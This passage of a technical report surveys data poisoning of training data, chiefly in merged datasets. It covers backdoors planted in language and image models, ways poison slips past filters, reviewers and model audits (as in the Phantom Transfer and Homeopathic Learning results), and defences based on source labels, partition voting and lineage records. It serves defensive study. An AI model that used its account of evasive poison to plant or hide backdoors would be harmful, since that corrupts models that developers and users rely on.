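If an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records, merging in more clean data gives little protection, and each new source gives an attacker another way in. Suppose each source has an independent probability *q* of containing an attacker's records. The probability that at least one of *k* sources contains them is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 1%, this is 4.9% for five sources and 39.5% for 50. The 1% is illustrative because nobody has measured the real figure.

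Some sources are riskier than others. If 49 controlled sources each have a 0.1% chance of being poisoned and one open website has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 24%, and most of that comes from the website. Excluding the website would reduce the risk far more than excluding half of the controlled sources.

Datasets copy from one another, so their risks of being poisoned are not independent. If 50 datasets are safe except for material from a shared ancestor with a 1% risk, the chance that any of them is poisoned is 1%, rather than the 39.5% it would be if each had an independent 1% risk. However, if the ancestor is poisoned, all 50 datasets are too.

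A compromised source must also supply enough records to affect the model. A contractor who writes only 100 pretraining documents cannot supply 250 poisoned ones, but 100 poisoned traces were enough in the fine-tuning experiment with tool-using agents.

Mixing weights change how many poisoned records end up in the training data. Under the resampling used for Olmo 3, 250 poisoned pages would become about 1,100 training records if they were among the mathematical web pages, but about 80 if they were among the general web pages, assuming they were sampled like any other pages. An attacker would therefore do better to target a small source that developers consider valuable. However, the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs were all different, so their results do not show whether a repeated copy works as well as a new document.

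Deduplication reduces the number of poisoned documents only if they resemble one another. In the comment-section simulation, it did not change how many survived. It can also raise the poisoning rate by removing clean copies. Exact deduplication removed about two-thirds of the web pages in Dolma 3, which would have tripled the share of any poisoned pages that had no duplicates.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that rewriting by a model removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. If a developer generates several versions of each page, a surviving claim could appear in more records than the attacker wrote.

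### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work that would otherwise fail. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these lists still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never in response to the comparison prompts.

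Longer training did not explain the result. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, the model still never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

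Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned record contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Let *t* and *g* be the model's weights on the task and the trigger when predicting the planted behaviour. Fitting the poisoned records requires only that *t* + *g* be about 1, and training tends to put most of this weight on the task. The clean records contain the task without the behaviour, so they push *t* towards 0, which leaves *g* near 1. The trigger then works on other tasks too.

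The number lists transmit a habit only between models that share the same starting parameters, but the researchers found the same pattern without that condition. They trained an image classifier on 500 mislabelled digits that carried a small mark, along with correctly labelled digits of other kinds. When they added 9,000 clean examples of the mislabelled kinds, the rate at which the mark caused errors on the other digits rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. The clean data has to resemble the poison in task and format, and unrelated data did not produce the effect by itself. Related datasets that a developer merges may well be similar enough.

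An optimisation procedure can also teach a model a planted response that is missing from the training text. Souly and colleagues describe *Winter Soldier*, a 2025 work by Bouaziz and colleagues, which used this method to teach a model responses to specific secret prompts. The prompts never appeared in the training data either, so a search for them would find nothing.

Given these results, approving sources one at a time is risky. A developer might train a small model on each new dataset, see no bad behaviour, and merge them all. The 5,000 number lists and the 100,000 clean ones would each pass that test, but a model trained on both would have the backdoor.

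## Whether inspecting the data finds poison of unknown origin

A developer who has lost the source labels can still inspect the records and the model trained on them. Every method of finding poison in them assumes that poisoned records differ from clean ones in a particular way, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to make poisoned records that violate it.

### Reading the records

Some filters look for text that reads oddly. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes ONION, a 2021 filter that deletes each word of a sentence in turn and uses a small language model to measure how much more predictable the rest becomes. If deleting a word makes the rest much more predictable, that word is probably a trigger. In tests on older language classifiers, ONION reduced the success of five attacks by over 40% on average and lowered ordinary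 accuracy by about 1%. ONION screens text that users send to a finished model, but a developer could score training records the same way.

ONION assumes that the trigger doesn't fit its surroundings, which is false when the trigger is a writing style or a phrase that suits the sentence. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a reviewing model on poisoned fine-tuning records that were fluent and on topic. Most configurations found no poison, and the best reached an F1 of only 0.378. Guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, also failed to flag Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agent traces.

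Other filters look for wrong labels. One method in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues gives each record the most common label among the records most similar to it. This works if mislabelled records are scattered among correct ones, but the survey also describes attacks that place poisoned records close together, so that none looks like an outlier.

People spot some kinds of poison better than programs do, but do little better than chance on the rest. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 professional inspectors and gave each of them 1,000 small labelled images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors found about 92% of the poisoned images when only the label was wrong, and about 89% when the attacker had changed both image and label. When the attacker had altered the image slightly and left a correct label, the inspectors missed over 86%. Flagging a tenth of the images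 at random would have missed about 90%. The inspectors also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

### Outliers inside the model

Raw text and pixels are hard to compare, so many defenders instead compare activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In the *BadNets* street-sign example, the training images labelled "speed limit" include real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers. The network uses different features to classify the two groups, so their activations may form two clusters, and a developer can examine the smaller one. In a related method, defenders look for a direction in which the activations vary unusually widely.

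These methods assume that the model represents clean records with the same label similarly and that poisoned ones share a distinct mark. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without information about the structure of the clean data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose one hospital prints a small cross in the corner of its X-rays and treats mostly severe cases. A model trained on data that includes these X-rays learns that the cross predicts severe disease, just as it would if an attacker had added the cross.

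Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they derive a detection algorithm with a guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker uses a weaker trigger or if a legitimate feature, such as the hospital's cross, is stronger than the backdoor.

### Records that the model learns too easily

Models tend to learn poisoned records faster than clean ones, because a trigger is usually a simpler clue than the content of an image. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) uses this in a method called HARVEY, which trains a model to recognise poisoned records. This is easier than training a model to recognise clean records, as earlier methods tried to do.

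The method scores each record with the loss *C*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the record's label and *C* is a constant. A low score means the model has learned the record well.

1. Train a model briefly on all the data and treat the best-learned half as suspects.
2. Train a new model on the suspects and make it unlearn the other records. Then treat every record with a loss below *C*/2 as a suspect, which means every record whose label the model gives a probability above one half. Repeat for 20 rounds, each time training on the best-learned half of the suspects.
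3. Use the model from the first round, which is less specialised in the backdoor, to pick out clean records among the remaining suspects.
4. Train the final model on everything except the records still under suspicion.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks on small image datasets. Without a defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded almost every time. With the defence HARVEY, none succeeded more than 2% of the time in the main tests, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Each of the four competing defences let at least one attack succeed more than 90% of the time. HARVEY doesn't need a set of records known to be clean, and running it on unpoisoned data did little harm.

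In one test, HARVEY caught all 5,000 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 but also threw out nearly 4,000 clean ones. Training took almost twice as long as usual, which is a trivial amount of extra computing for small images but a very large amount for a language model.

The tests also used a lot of poison, usually 10% of the images and never less than 0.5% in the main experiments. Even 0.5% is about 3,000 times the rate that was enough to poison the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. HARVEY would fail against poison that is no easier to learn than clean data, and the researchers tested it only on image classifiers.

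### Testing the finished model

A developer can also check the model for a backdoor instead of inspecting the data. One method in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues calculates, for each label, the smallest change to images of other things that makes the model give them that label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, that change may be the trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small.

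Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to get a language model to output poisoned records it has memorised, then searches the output for recurring strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The same paper warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor with such a trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, although comparison with a second model made that text stand out.

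Recovering a trigger lets the developer search the training data for it. The search will find nothing if the trigger never appeared in the data, as in *Winter Soldier*.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ask whether knowledge of old backdoors helps against new ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to compare a clean model with backdoored versions of it. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested backdoors they had not used to find these features. Suppressing a single feature reduced the success of one by 96% and of another by 79%.

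Detection worked less well. A classifier trained on one backdoor had an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.81 on the others, depending on the model. It also separates prompts with a trigger from prompts without one, so a developer can use it to detect when somebody uses the backdoor, but not to find the poisoned training records.

The features may be more useful for prevention. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed them during training, one backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 3%, without anyone having to find the poison. In another model, a different backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. The features transferred less well to some backdoors that cause refusals and to those an attacker writes directly into the model's parameters.

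This approach needs a clean version of the model for comparison. The audit in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines only a model's parameters, but it also needs clean models for comparison, namely the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Neither method is reliable if the poison entered during pretraining, because the base model then has the backdoor too.

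No test of this kind can catch everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the model looking exactly like an honestly trained one. The proof covers model poisoning, so it doesn't show that data poisoning can be hidden equally well.

### A guarantee for attacks that work

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain kind of successful attack must leave a detectable trace. Its test compares a model trained on known clean data with one trained on the suspect data.

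For each test item, both models produce a set of plausible labels. A standard statistical method chooses the sets so that each contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for an ε the developer picks. If the two datasets are clean and independent, both sets contain the correct label with a probability of at least (1 − ε)². The probability that they have no label in common is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% when ε is 5%. With an effective backdoor, the poisoned model's set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set excludes it, so the sets cannot overlap.

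In an experiment on small images with 0.01% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The test missed 6.4% of the images with a trigger and raised no false alarms. At a poisoning rate of 0.002%, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the test missed 48% of the images with a trigger. The guarantee covers only effective attacks, and a backdoor that works only some of the time can be harder to detect.

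The data must also have a fixed list of labels, which rules out ordinary language-model training, and the attack must use a trigger. The clean data must be exchangeable, meaning the order of the records carries no information. Most importantly, the developer needs a dataset known to be clean, and Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how large it has to be.

A developer who can't trace the data may have no dataset known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues studied five other defences that need clean examples and found that a small amount of poison in those examples can make the defences fail. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean examples, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

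Automatic selection of clean examples can be worse than chance. Zeng and colleagues tested a method that chose the 100 images closest to the model's representation of a typical class member. All 100 were poisoned, while a random choice would have included about ten poisoned images. Their own program, META-SIFT, splits the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It selected purely clean examples under a wide range of attacks. The method assumes that the two parts differ most when one is clean and the other is poisoned.

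### Poison that survived eleven defences

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against poisoned data that looks normal. The records are ordinary instructions with short, sensible answers, yet models trained on them come to favour a chosen person, religion or country. The researchers asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean records almost never named it.

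The researchers tried eleven treatments of the data, including random deletion as a comparison. Some treatments relied on information a defender would not realistically have. One gave a reviewing model a full description of the attack and its target, and another trained a classifier on examples of the actual poison. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers that named the target after the model was trained on the treated data.

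| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Comparing word frequencies with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Review by a model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Clustering numerical summaries of the text | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Filtering by a classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
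| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The word-frequency filters and reviewing models caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned records. Their simpler versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they barely beat chance. The filters were sound, since both caught every poisoned record in a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. Paraphrasing reduced the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%, a larger effect than the paper's summary suggests, but it failed for the United Kingdom. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

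Questioning the trained model directly worked better than filtering the data. A judge suspected a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questioning was much less effective when the researchers made the preference depend on a trigger.

The attack is less suited to a large merged dataset than these results suggest. By default, all the records were poisoned, or half of them in the version with a trigger. The effect depended on the share of poisoned records, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 records worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. An attacker with a few hundred records among a million would probably achieve nothing this way. The danger is greater in post-training, where one supplier may provide a large part of a small dataset.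 Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

Data attribution, which estimates how much each training record contributed to a behaviour, may not help either. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), the method doesn't reliably filter out data that passes hidden traits from one model to another.

### Why most alarms are false

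The rarity of poisoned records is a problem even for a detector that can recognise them. Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 records are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned records but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

- Poisoned records flagged: 0.95 × 250 = 237.5
- Clean records flagged: 0.01 × 999,750 = 9,997.5
- All records flagged: about 10,235, of which about 2.3% are poisoned
- Poisoned records missed: 12 or 13

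A clean dataset of this size would produce 10,000 alarms, so the number of alarms is weak evidence of whether an attack has occurred. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.024% of clean records. The example already assumes a low false-alarm rate by the standard of existing methods. In the HARVEY test that caught all the poison, the method discarded 8.8% of the clean images. At the same error rates, it would flag about 88,000 clean records here along with the 250 poisoned ones.

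The detector in the example is still useful if the developer can do without everything it flags. Deleting those records would remove 1% of the data and leave 12 or 13 poisoned records, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Deletion makes sense for web text, where a lost page usually has many substitutes.

The flagged records are also much better to search than the whole dataset, because poison is about 93 times as common among them. One person could read all 10,235 in about 170 hours, at a minute each. If reviewers were as accurate as the inspectors in *META-SIFT* were with altered images and labels, they would narrow these records to about 1,125, of which 19% would be poisoned. If the poison were of the kind those inspectors mostly missed, reviewers would find only about 33 of the 250 poisoned records.

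### What merging adds to the difficulty

All these methods rely on some definition of a normal record, but what is normal varies between the sources in a merged dataset, which differ in layout, vocabulary, equipment and labelling habits. False alarms would therefore probably fall mostly on small sources that look unusual. If one clinic had supplied 10,000 of the million records in its own layout, the 9,998 false alarms could be almost its entire contribution. Deleting them would remove only 1% of the data, but the model would learn almost nothing about that clinic's patients.

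Differences between sources can be stronger than anything an attacker adds. In the COVID-19 collections, a model could identify which dataset an X-ray came from even when the image didn't include the lungs. If a developer clustered the activations for images labelled as free of COVID-19, the X-rays of small children from the pneumonia dataset might well form their own cluster. A reviewer without source labels would have to work out whether that cluster was the result of an attack.

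Data from an honest source can also be suspiciously easy to learn, for instance if all the records follow one template. Zhao and Wressnegger tested a similar case by replacing part of their clean data with copies of a single clean image, which an attacker might do to create a decoy. HARVEY still blocked the backdoors but discarded more clean images. In the hardest case, its F1 fell from 80% to 53%, and the final model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.4%, partly because the copies had displaced real images.

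Clean data from only one of the sources doesn't solve the problem. The detection guarantee limits false alarms only for test items that could have come from either dataset, and images from a new clinic may not meet that condition. META-SIFT might separate records by hospital instead of by whether they are poisoned, since a model trained on one hospital's images may do badly on the other's. In the *Phantom Transfer* tests, the word-frequency filter picked out details such as code formatting, which one would expect to differ between two clean datasets.

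None of these experiments compared a detector's results on the same poison before and after merging, so nobody knows how large the effect is. Merging may sometimes help the defender, because clean data from other sources dilutes attacks like *Phantom Transfer*. With source labels, a reviewer could at least check whether an odd cluster of records came from a single supplier. But such a cluster could come from an honest clinic with unusual equipment or from a hostile contractor, and the reviewer would still have to find out which.

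## What source labels add, according to learning theory

Learning theorists have compared how well any program can learn from partly corrupted data when the records come in one merged list and when they are also grouped by source. The detection experiments don't include this comparison. Anonymous source labels are enough to provide the grouping, since the program doesn't need the sources' names or reputations.

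*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) makes the most direct comparison. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. In the paper's basic setting, *N* sources supply *m* records each, and the honest sources all draw their records from the same population. An attacker who controls a share α of the sources can see everyone's data, knows which learning program the developer will use, and can replace the records in those sources with anything.

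### The floor under a merged dataset

If the developer merges the sources before training, no amount of data guarantees an error close to zero. For every program that trains on merged data, there is a task that some model could perform perfectly, and an attack that raises the program's error on that task above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1/20, where α is the fraction of sources that are corrupted. If one source in ten is corrupted, this bound is about 1.4%.

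The proof uses a task with one common kind of input and one rare kind. Suppose ten hospitals send 1,000 X-rays each, and 5.6% of honest X-rays are of the rare kind. Nine honest hospitals then send about 500 correctly labeled rare images. An attacker who controls the tenth counts these and sends the same number with the opposite label. The merged list would look the same if the attacker's label were the true one, so the program has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it mislabels every rare image, or 5.6% of all images. The theorem's error floor is lower because the proof uses cautious estimates. If every hospital sends a hundred times as many images, the two counts are still equal and the program still has to guess.

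Source labels break the tie by showing that nine hospitals gave the rare images one label and only one hospital gave them the other. Each of the nine honest hospitals has about 56 of these images, while the tenth has 500.

An attacker confined to a few sources is weaker than one who can corrupt the same share of records anywhere. For the stronger attacker, Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that puts the floor at α/(1 − α), or 11% in this example. The 1.4% floor already applies to the confined attacker, so the improvement from learning with separate sources has to come from knowing the grouping, not just from the attacker having less freedom. The theorem implies that no program can avoid this fragility on all tasks, not that every merged dataset is this fragile.

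### A filter that compares whole sources

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that a program with the grouping can bring its error as close as it likes to the best possible, provided that fewer than half of the sources are corrupted and each source supplies enough records. The program works in three steps:

1. For each pair of sources, find the model whose average error differs most between the two. That difference is the distance between the sources. In symbols, it is the largest value of |*R*ᵢ(*h*) − *R*ⱼ(*h*)| over all models *h* that the developer might train, where *R*ᵢ(*h*) is the average error of *h* on source *i*.
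2. Keep a source if its distance from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold.
3. Merge the sources that remain and train on them in the ordinary way.

Honest sources resemble one another more closely as their datasets grow, and they are in the majority, so they all pass. A corrupted source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, and then it can't do much harm. In the hospital example, a model that labels every image correctly makes no errors on the honest hospitals' data but has a 50% error rate on the attacker's, so the tenth hospital fails. To stay under a ten-percentage-point threshold, the attacker could mislabel at most about 100 images, and the 500 correct ones would outnumber them.

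The model's error exceeds that of the best possible model by an amount of order 1/√(*km*) + α/√*m*, where *k* is the number of honest sources. The first term is the excess error if the developer had only the honest data. The second is the error added by the attack, and it shrinks as each source grows. With nine honest hospitals and one corrupted one, the sum is 0.43/√*m*. A hospital training on its own data alone would have an excess error of order 1/√*m*, so it gains from pooling even though one of its partners is hostile.

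"Of order" leaves out some large constants. With α = 0.1, ten sources and 95% confidence, the guarantee from the full formula falls below 1.4% only when each source has more than about 200,000 records, even without the terms for the complexity of the model. The filter may well work with less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The guarantee is also weaker if the attacker can look at all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt. The analysis doesn't account for computing time, although step 1 requires a search through every model the developer might train, which is hardly possible for a large neural network.

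*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a further reason for caution about large models. It studies two simple kinds of model, trained with averaging rules that limit the influence of any one record. With *H* honest and *P* poisoned records, attackers can make training settle on almost any model they choose once the model has about 169*H*²/*P*² parameters, or roughly 1.7 million if 1% of the data is poisoned. In a large model, each honest record pulls training in a direction almost unrelated to the right one and to the pulls of other honest records, while the poisoned records can all pull the same way.

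Hoang argues that developers should apply the averaging rule to whole sources. Security would then depend on the share of hostile sources instead of the amount of poisoned data. He also conjectures that the safe model size grows in proportion to the number of records per source. His extension to neural networks is informal.

### Why large sources leave an attacker less room

The term α/√*m* also appears in earlier work on a simpler problem. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies how to estimate the probability of each of several outcomes, such as which word people type after a given phrase. In this example, each phone supplies a batch of records, and attackers control a small share of the phones. The error is the sum, over all words, of the absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities. If the honest phones all follow the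 same probabilities, the unavoidable error is of order α/√*m*, even with infinitely many phones. (The paper writes this as ε/√*k*, where ε is the corrupted share and *k* is the number of records per source.)

Suppose one phone in 1,000 is hostile. If each phone supplies a single record, grouping the records by phone adds no information, so the unavoidable error is the same as for a merged list, of order 0.001. If each phone supplies 10,000 records, grouping reduces the error a hundredfold, to order 0.00001.

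The square root comes from chance variation. Suppose people choose a word half the time. In a batch of 10,000 choices, an honest phone's figure will usually be within one percentage point of 50%. A hostile phone that reports 60% stands out, and the developer can drop it. One that reports 51% looks like an honest phone, but if a thousandth of the phones do this, they move the overall average by only a thousandth of a percentage point. If each phone sends only one record, every hostile phone can report the word without looking unusual.

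Qiao and Valiant's method was too slow for most uses, and they proved its accuracy only when fewer than one source in 900 was corrupted. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a fast method and proves that it works with up to 40% of the sources corrupted, though with a slightly larger error. For any set of words, the method compares each source's frequency with the median across all sources. It ignores small differences, squares the large ones to get a score, and removes sources at random with probabilities proportional to their scores. Each source it removes has at least a 95% chance of being corrupted. In simulations with up to 49% of sources corrupted, the method did nearly as well as one that was given the list of corrupted sources.

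These results apply better to data from millions of phones than to data from ten hospitals. Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, note that reaching the limit takes on the order of *n*/α² sources, where *n* is the number of possible outcomes, unless the developer knows something about the shape of the frequencies. With 10,000 words and one hostile phone in 1,000 (α = 0.001), that is ten billion phones. With a million phones of 10,000 records each, sampling error alone would be of order 0.001, as large as the damage the attacker could do to a merged list. Source labels would then improve the result much less than the hundredfold comparison suggests.

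### One source, one vote

A bound on average error is of little use for judging any particular prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a separate guarantee for each prediction. A hash function assigns each record to one of several groups based on the record's content. The developer trains a separate model on each group and uses the models' most common answer as the prediction.

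Adding or deleting a record changes one group and therefore at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give one to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The vote can therefore withstand this many added or deleted records:

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. If 71 of 100 models choose one answer and 20 choose the next, the result is 25. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 inserted images for at least half the test images of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they could do so against only nine.

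Suppose one contractor supplies 1,000 poisoned records. Hashing by content sends about ten of them to each of the 100 groups and almost certainly reaches every group. The guarantee covered only 25 records, so it no longer applies. If the developer instead assigns all of a source's records to the same group, the contractor can change only one vote, however many records it supplies. The same lead of 51 votes would then withstand 25 hostile sources.

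*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for federated learning, in which phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data. One version of the method assigns participants to groups by hashing their user IDs, and its guarantee depends on the number of malicious participants instead of the number of poisoned records. With 1,000 participants, 100 of them malicious, split into 500 groups, the method guaranteed correct answers on 81% of handwritten digits whatever the attackers did. Hashing the source column of a merged dataset should allow the same kind of guarantee. This is an inference from the paper's result, but the counting argument carries over directly.

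The attack can still fail without the guarantee. Ten poisoned records per model may be too few to plant anything, since 100 failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Hashing by content dilutes the poison across models, while grouping by source concentrates it in one model, which the others must outvote. Dilution fails against a supplier who can contribute 25,000 poisoned records, because every group would then contain about 250.

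Both forms of voting take a lot of computation and data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that such methods can require thousands of models, all of which have to run for every prediction, and far more data than a single model needs. Voting also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't easily extend to a chatbot. A better voting scheme may not help much, because under the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partitioning already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection against a given number of poisoned records. A much stronger guarantee would then need extra information, and source labels are one candidate.

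### When honest sources differ

Except for the voting guarantees, these results assume that honest sources draw from the same or nearly the same population. Sources in merged collections seldom do. In the COVID-19 collections, the filter of Konstantinov and colleagues might well have rejected the pneumonia X-rays of small children because they differed from everything else. If every hospital had its own equipment and patients, there might be no source close to half of the others, and the filter would discard them all. The developer could raise the threshold, but that would also let in more poison.

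Qiao and Valiant allow each honest source to differ from the target frequencies by up to η. The unavoidable error is then at least 2η + α/√(2*m*), where α is the fraction of sources that are hostile and *m* is the number of records per source. If η is 0.01, one source in 1,000 is hostile and every source supplies 10,000 records, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.000007. Larger sources reduce only the second term. Labels still limit the error an attacker can add, but nearly all of the bound in this example comes from honest sources differing from the target frequencies.

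For models that classify inputs, Konstantinov and colleagues summarise three earlier results:

- Qiao (2018) considered sources that have different inputs but agree on how to label them. A developer can still learn a reliable model for each source, but not a single reliable model for all of them.
- Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can make any chosen fault in the model more likely, by an amount at least proportional to the share of corrupted sources.
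- Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) could give different sources different weights and still prove a guarantee, but their method needs some data that the developer already trusts, as some of the detectors in the previous section do.

Voting can also fail when sources hold different kinds of data. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 participants 50 images of handwritten digits, covering only two of the ten digits. When the researchers grouped participants with the same digits, the vote was right only 26.7% of the time, even with no attacker, because a model trained only on zeros and ones, for example, can't vote for a seven. Random grouping raised accuracy to 89.7%, and deliberately mixing participants with different digits raised it to 90.2%. Deliberate mixing also kept guaranteed accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious participants, while random grouping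 did so with only up to two.

A developer who partitions a merged dataset should therefore keep each source whole but put several dissimilar sources in each group. Source labels are enough to keep each source whole, but not to judge which sources are dissimilar. Nakada and colleagues estimate dissimilarity from how each participant's data changes a model in one round of training, and they acknowledge that an attacker could distort that estimate to influence which group it is put in.

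### Rare triggers

The filter and the word-frequency methods limit average error, which a backdoor hardly affects. Suppose a source has 100,000 records, and 250 of them contain a trigger and a planted response. Those 250 can change any model's average error on that source by at most 0.25 percentage points, so the source would pass the filter unless the threshold were extremely strict. In the pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor.

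Konstantinov and colleagues prove that rare inputs remain a weakness even with perfect source labels. For any learning program and any number of sources, some attack can raise the error above α/(8*m*) with a probability of more than 1/20. The proof uses an input so rare that most sources don't contain it. The attacker copies the honest sources that do and reverses the input's label, so that equal numbers of sources give each label. With one corrupted source in ten (α = 0.1) and 1,000 records per source (*m* = 1,000), the input makes up one record in 20,000, and the attack can raise the error above one in 80,000. That is negligible as an average, but rare inputs matter to anyone worried about a backdoor. An attacker can even choose a trigger that appears in no honest source.

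Voting works better, because its guarantee covers each input separately. Researchers disagree about whether this includes backdoors. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* states that partitioning methods can't be used to reason about them, while *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that they can, provided the trigger doesn't work on a model trained without poison. The second position is more convincing, because a guarantee for each input also applies to inputs with a trigger, and the models that never saw the poison will treat the trigger like any other irrelevant detail. Cao and colleagues also define their guaranteed accuracy for images that contain a trigger. The condition on the trigger still matters, because a sticker that covers most of a road sign could make even a clean model misclassify it.

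### Attackers with many names

All of these guarantees depend on the number of hostile sources, so an attacker who can invent sources can defeat them. Suppose there are nine honest hospitals, and an attacker registers under ten names and sends similar false data under each. Every false hospital is close to nine of the 18 others, which is half, so the filter keeps it. Every honest hospital is close to only eight, so the filter removes all nine and the developer trains entirely on the attacker's data.

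Cao and colleagues assume that participants can't change their user IDs after registering, which stops an attacker from choosing a group. The attacker could still register repeatedly, and Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer could simulate many phones. A false label on a re-uploaded dataset would have a similar effect, because the poison would count as part of an honest source.

An attacker can also reach many sources without forging anything. In the comment-section attack described earlier, the 250 poisoned pages could be on 250 real websites, each correctly labelled. If a developer divided the websites at random among 100 groups, about 92 groups would receive at least one poisoned page, the same number as if the developer had ignored the labels and assigned pages to groups by hashing them.

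Copying between datasets causes the opposite error, making one source look like many. If several datasets copied from the same poisoned source, the filter could wrongly accept them as honest because they agree. To count sources correctly, the developer would need to know which dataset supplied each record and where that dataset got it.

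## What lineage tools record and where they stop

Most software that tracks where data comes from does so for files or whole datasets. The few formats that can describe a single record rely on the dataset's builder to supply the details.

### Events in a pipeline

*PROV-O* (2013) is a vocabulary for describing how something came to exist, published by W3C, the web's main standards body. It uses links to connect entities (such as an image or a dataset), activities (such as removing patients' names) and agents (people, organisations or programs). An X-ray in a merged dataset could have a "derived from" link to the hospital's original file, a "generated by" link to a cleaning run and an "attributed to" link to the hospital. A dataset can also be a collection with each record as a member, so PROV-O can describe single records, but somebody has to write the software that creates all those entries.

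PROV's basic "derived from" link doesn't record whether an item needs all of its sources or only one of them, which a developer needs to know when withdrawing a source. In the earlier medical example, the burns page and the labelled image would each have one link to supplier B and one to supplier D. The links wouldn't show that the page can stay in the dataset without D, because B also sent it, while the image can't. A careful builder could instead mark the two copies of the page as alternates, a separate kind of link that W3C defines for things such as backup copies.

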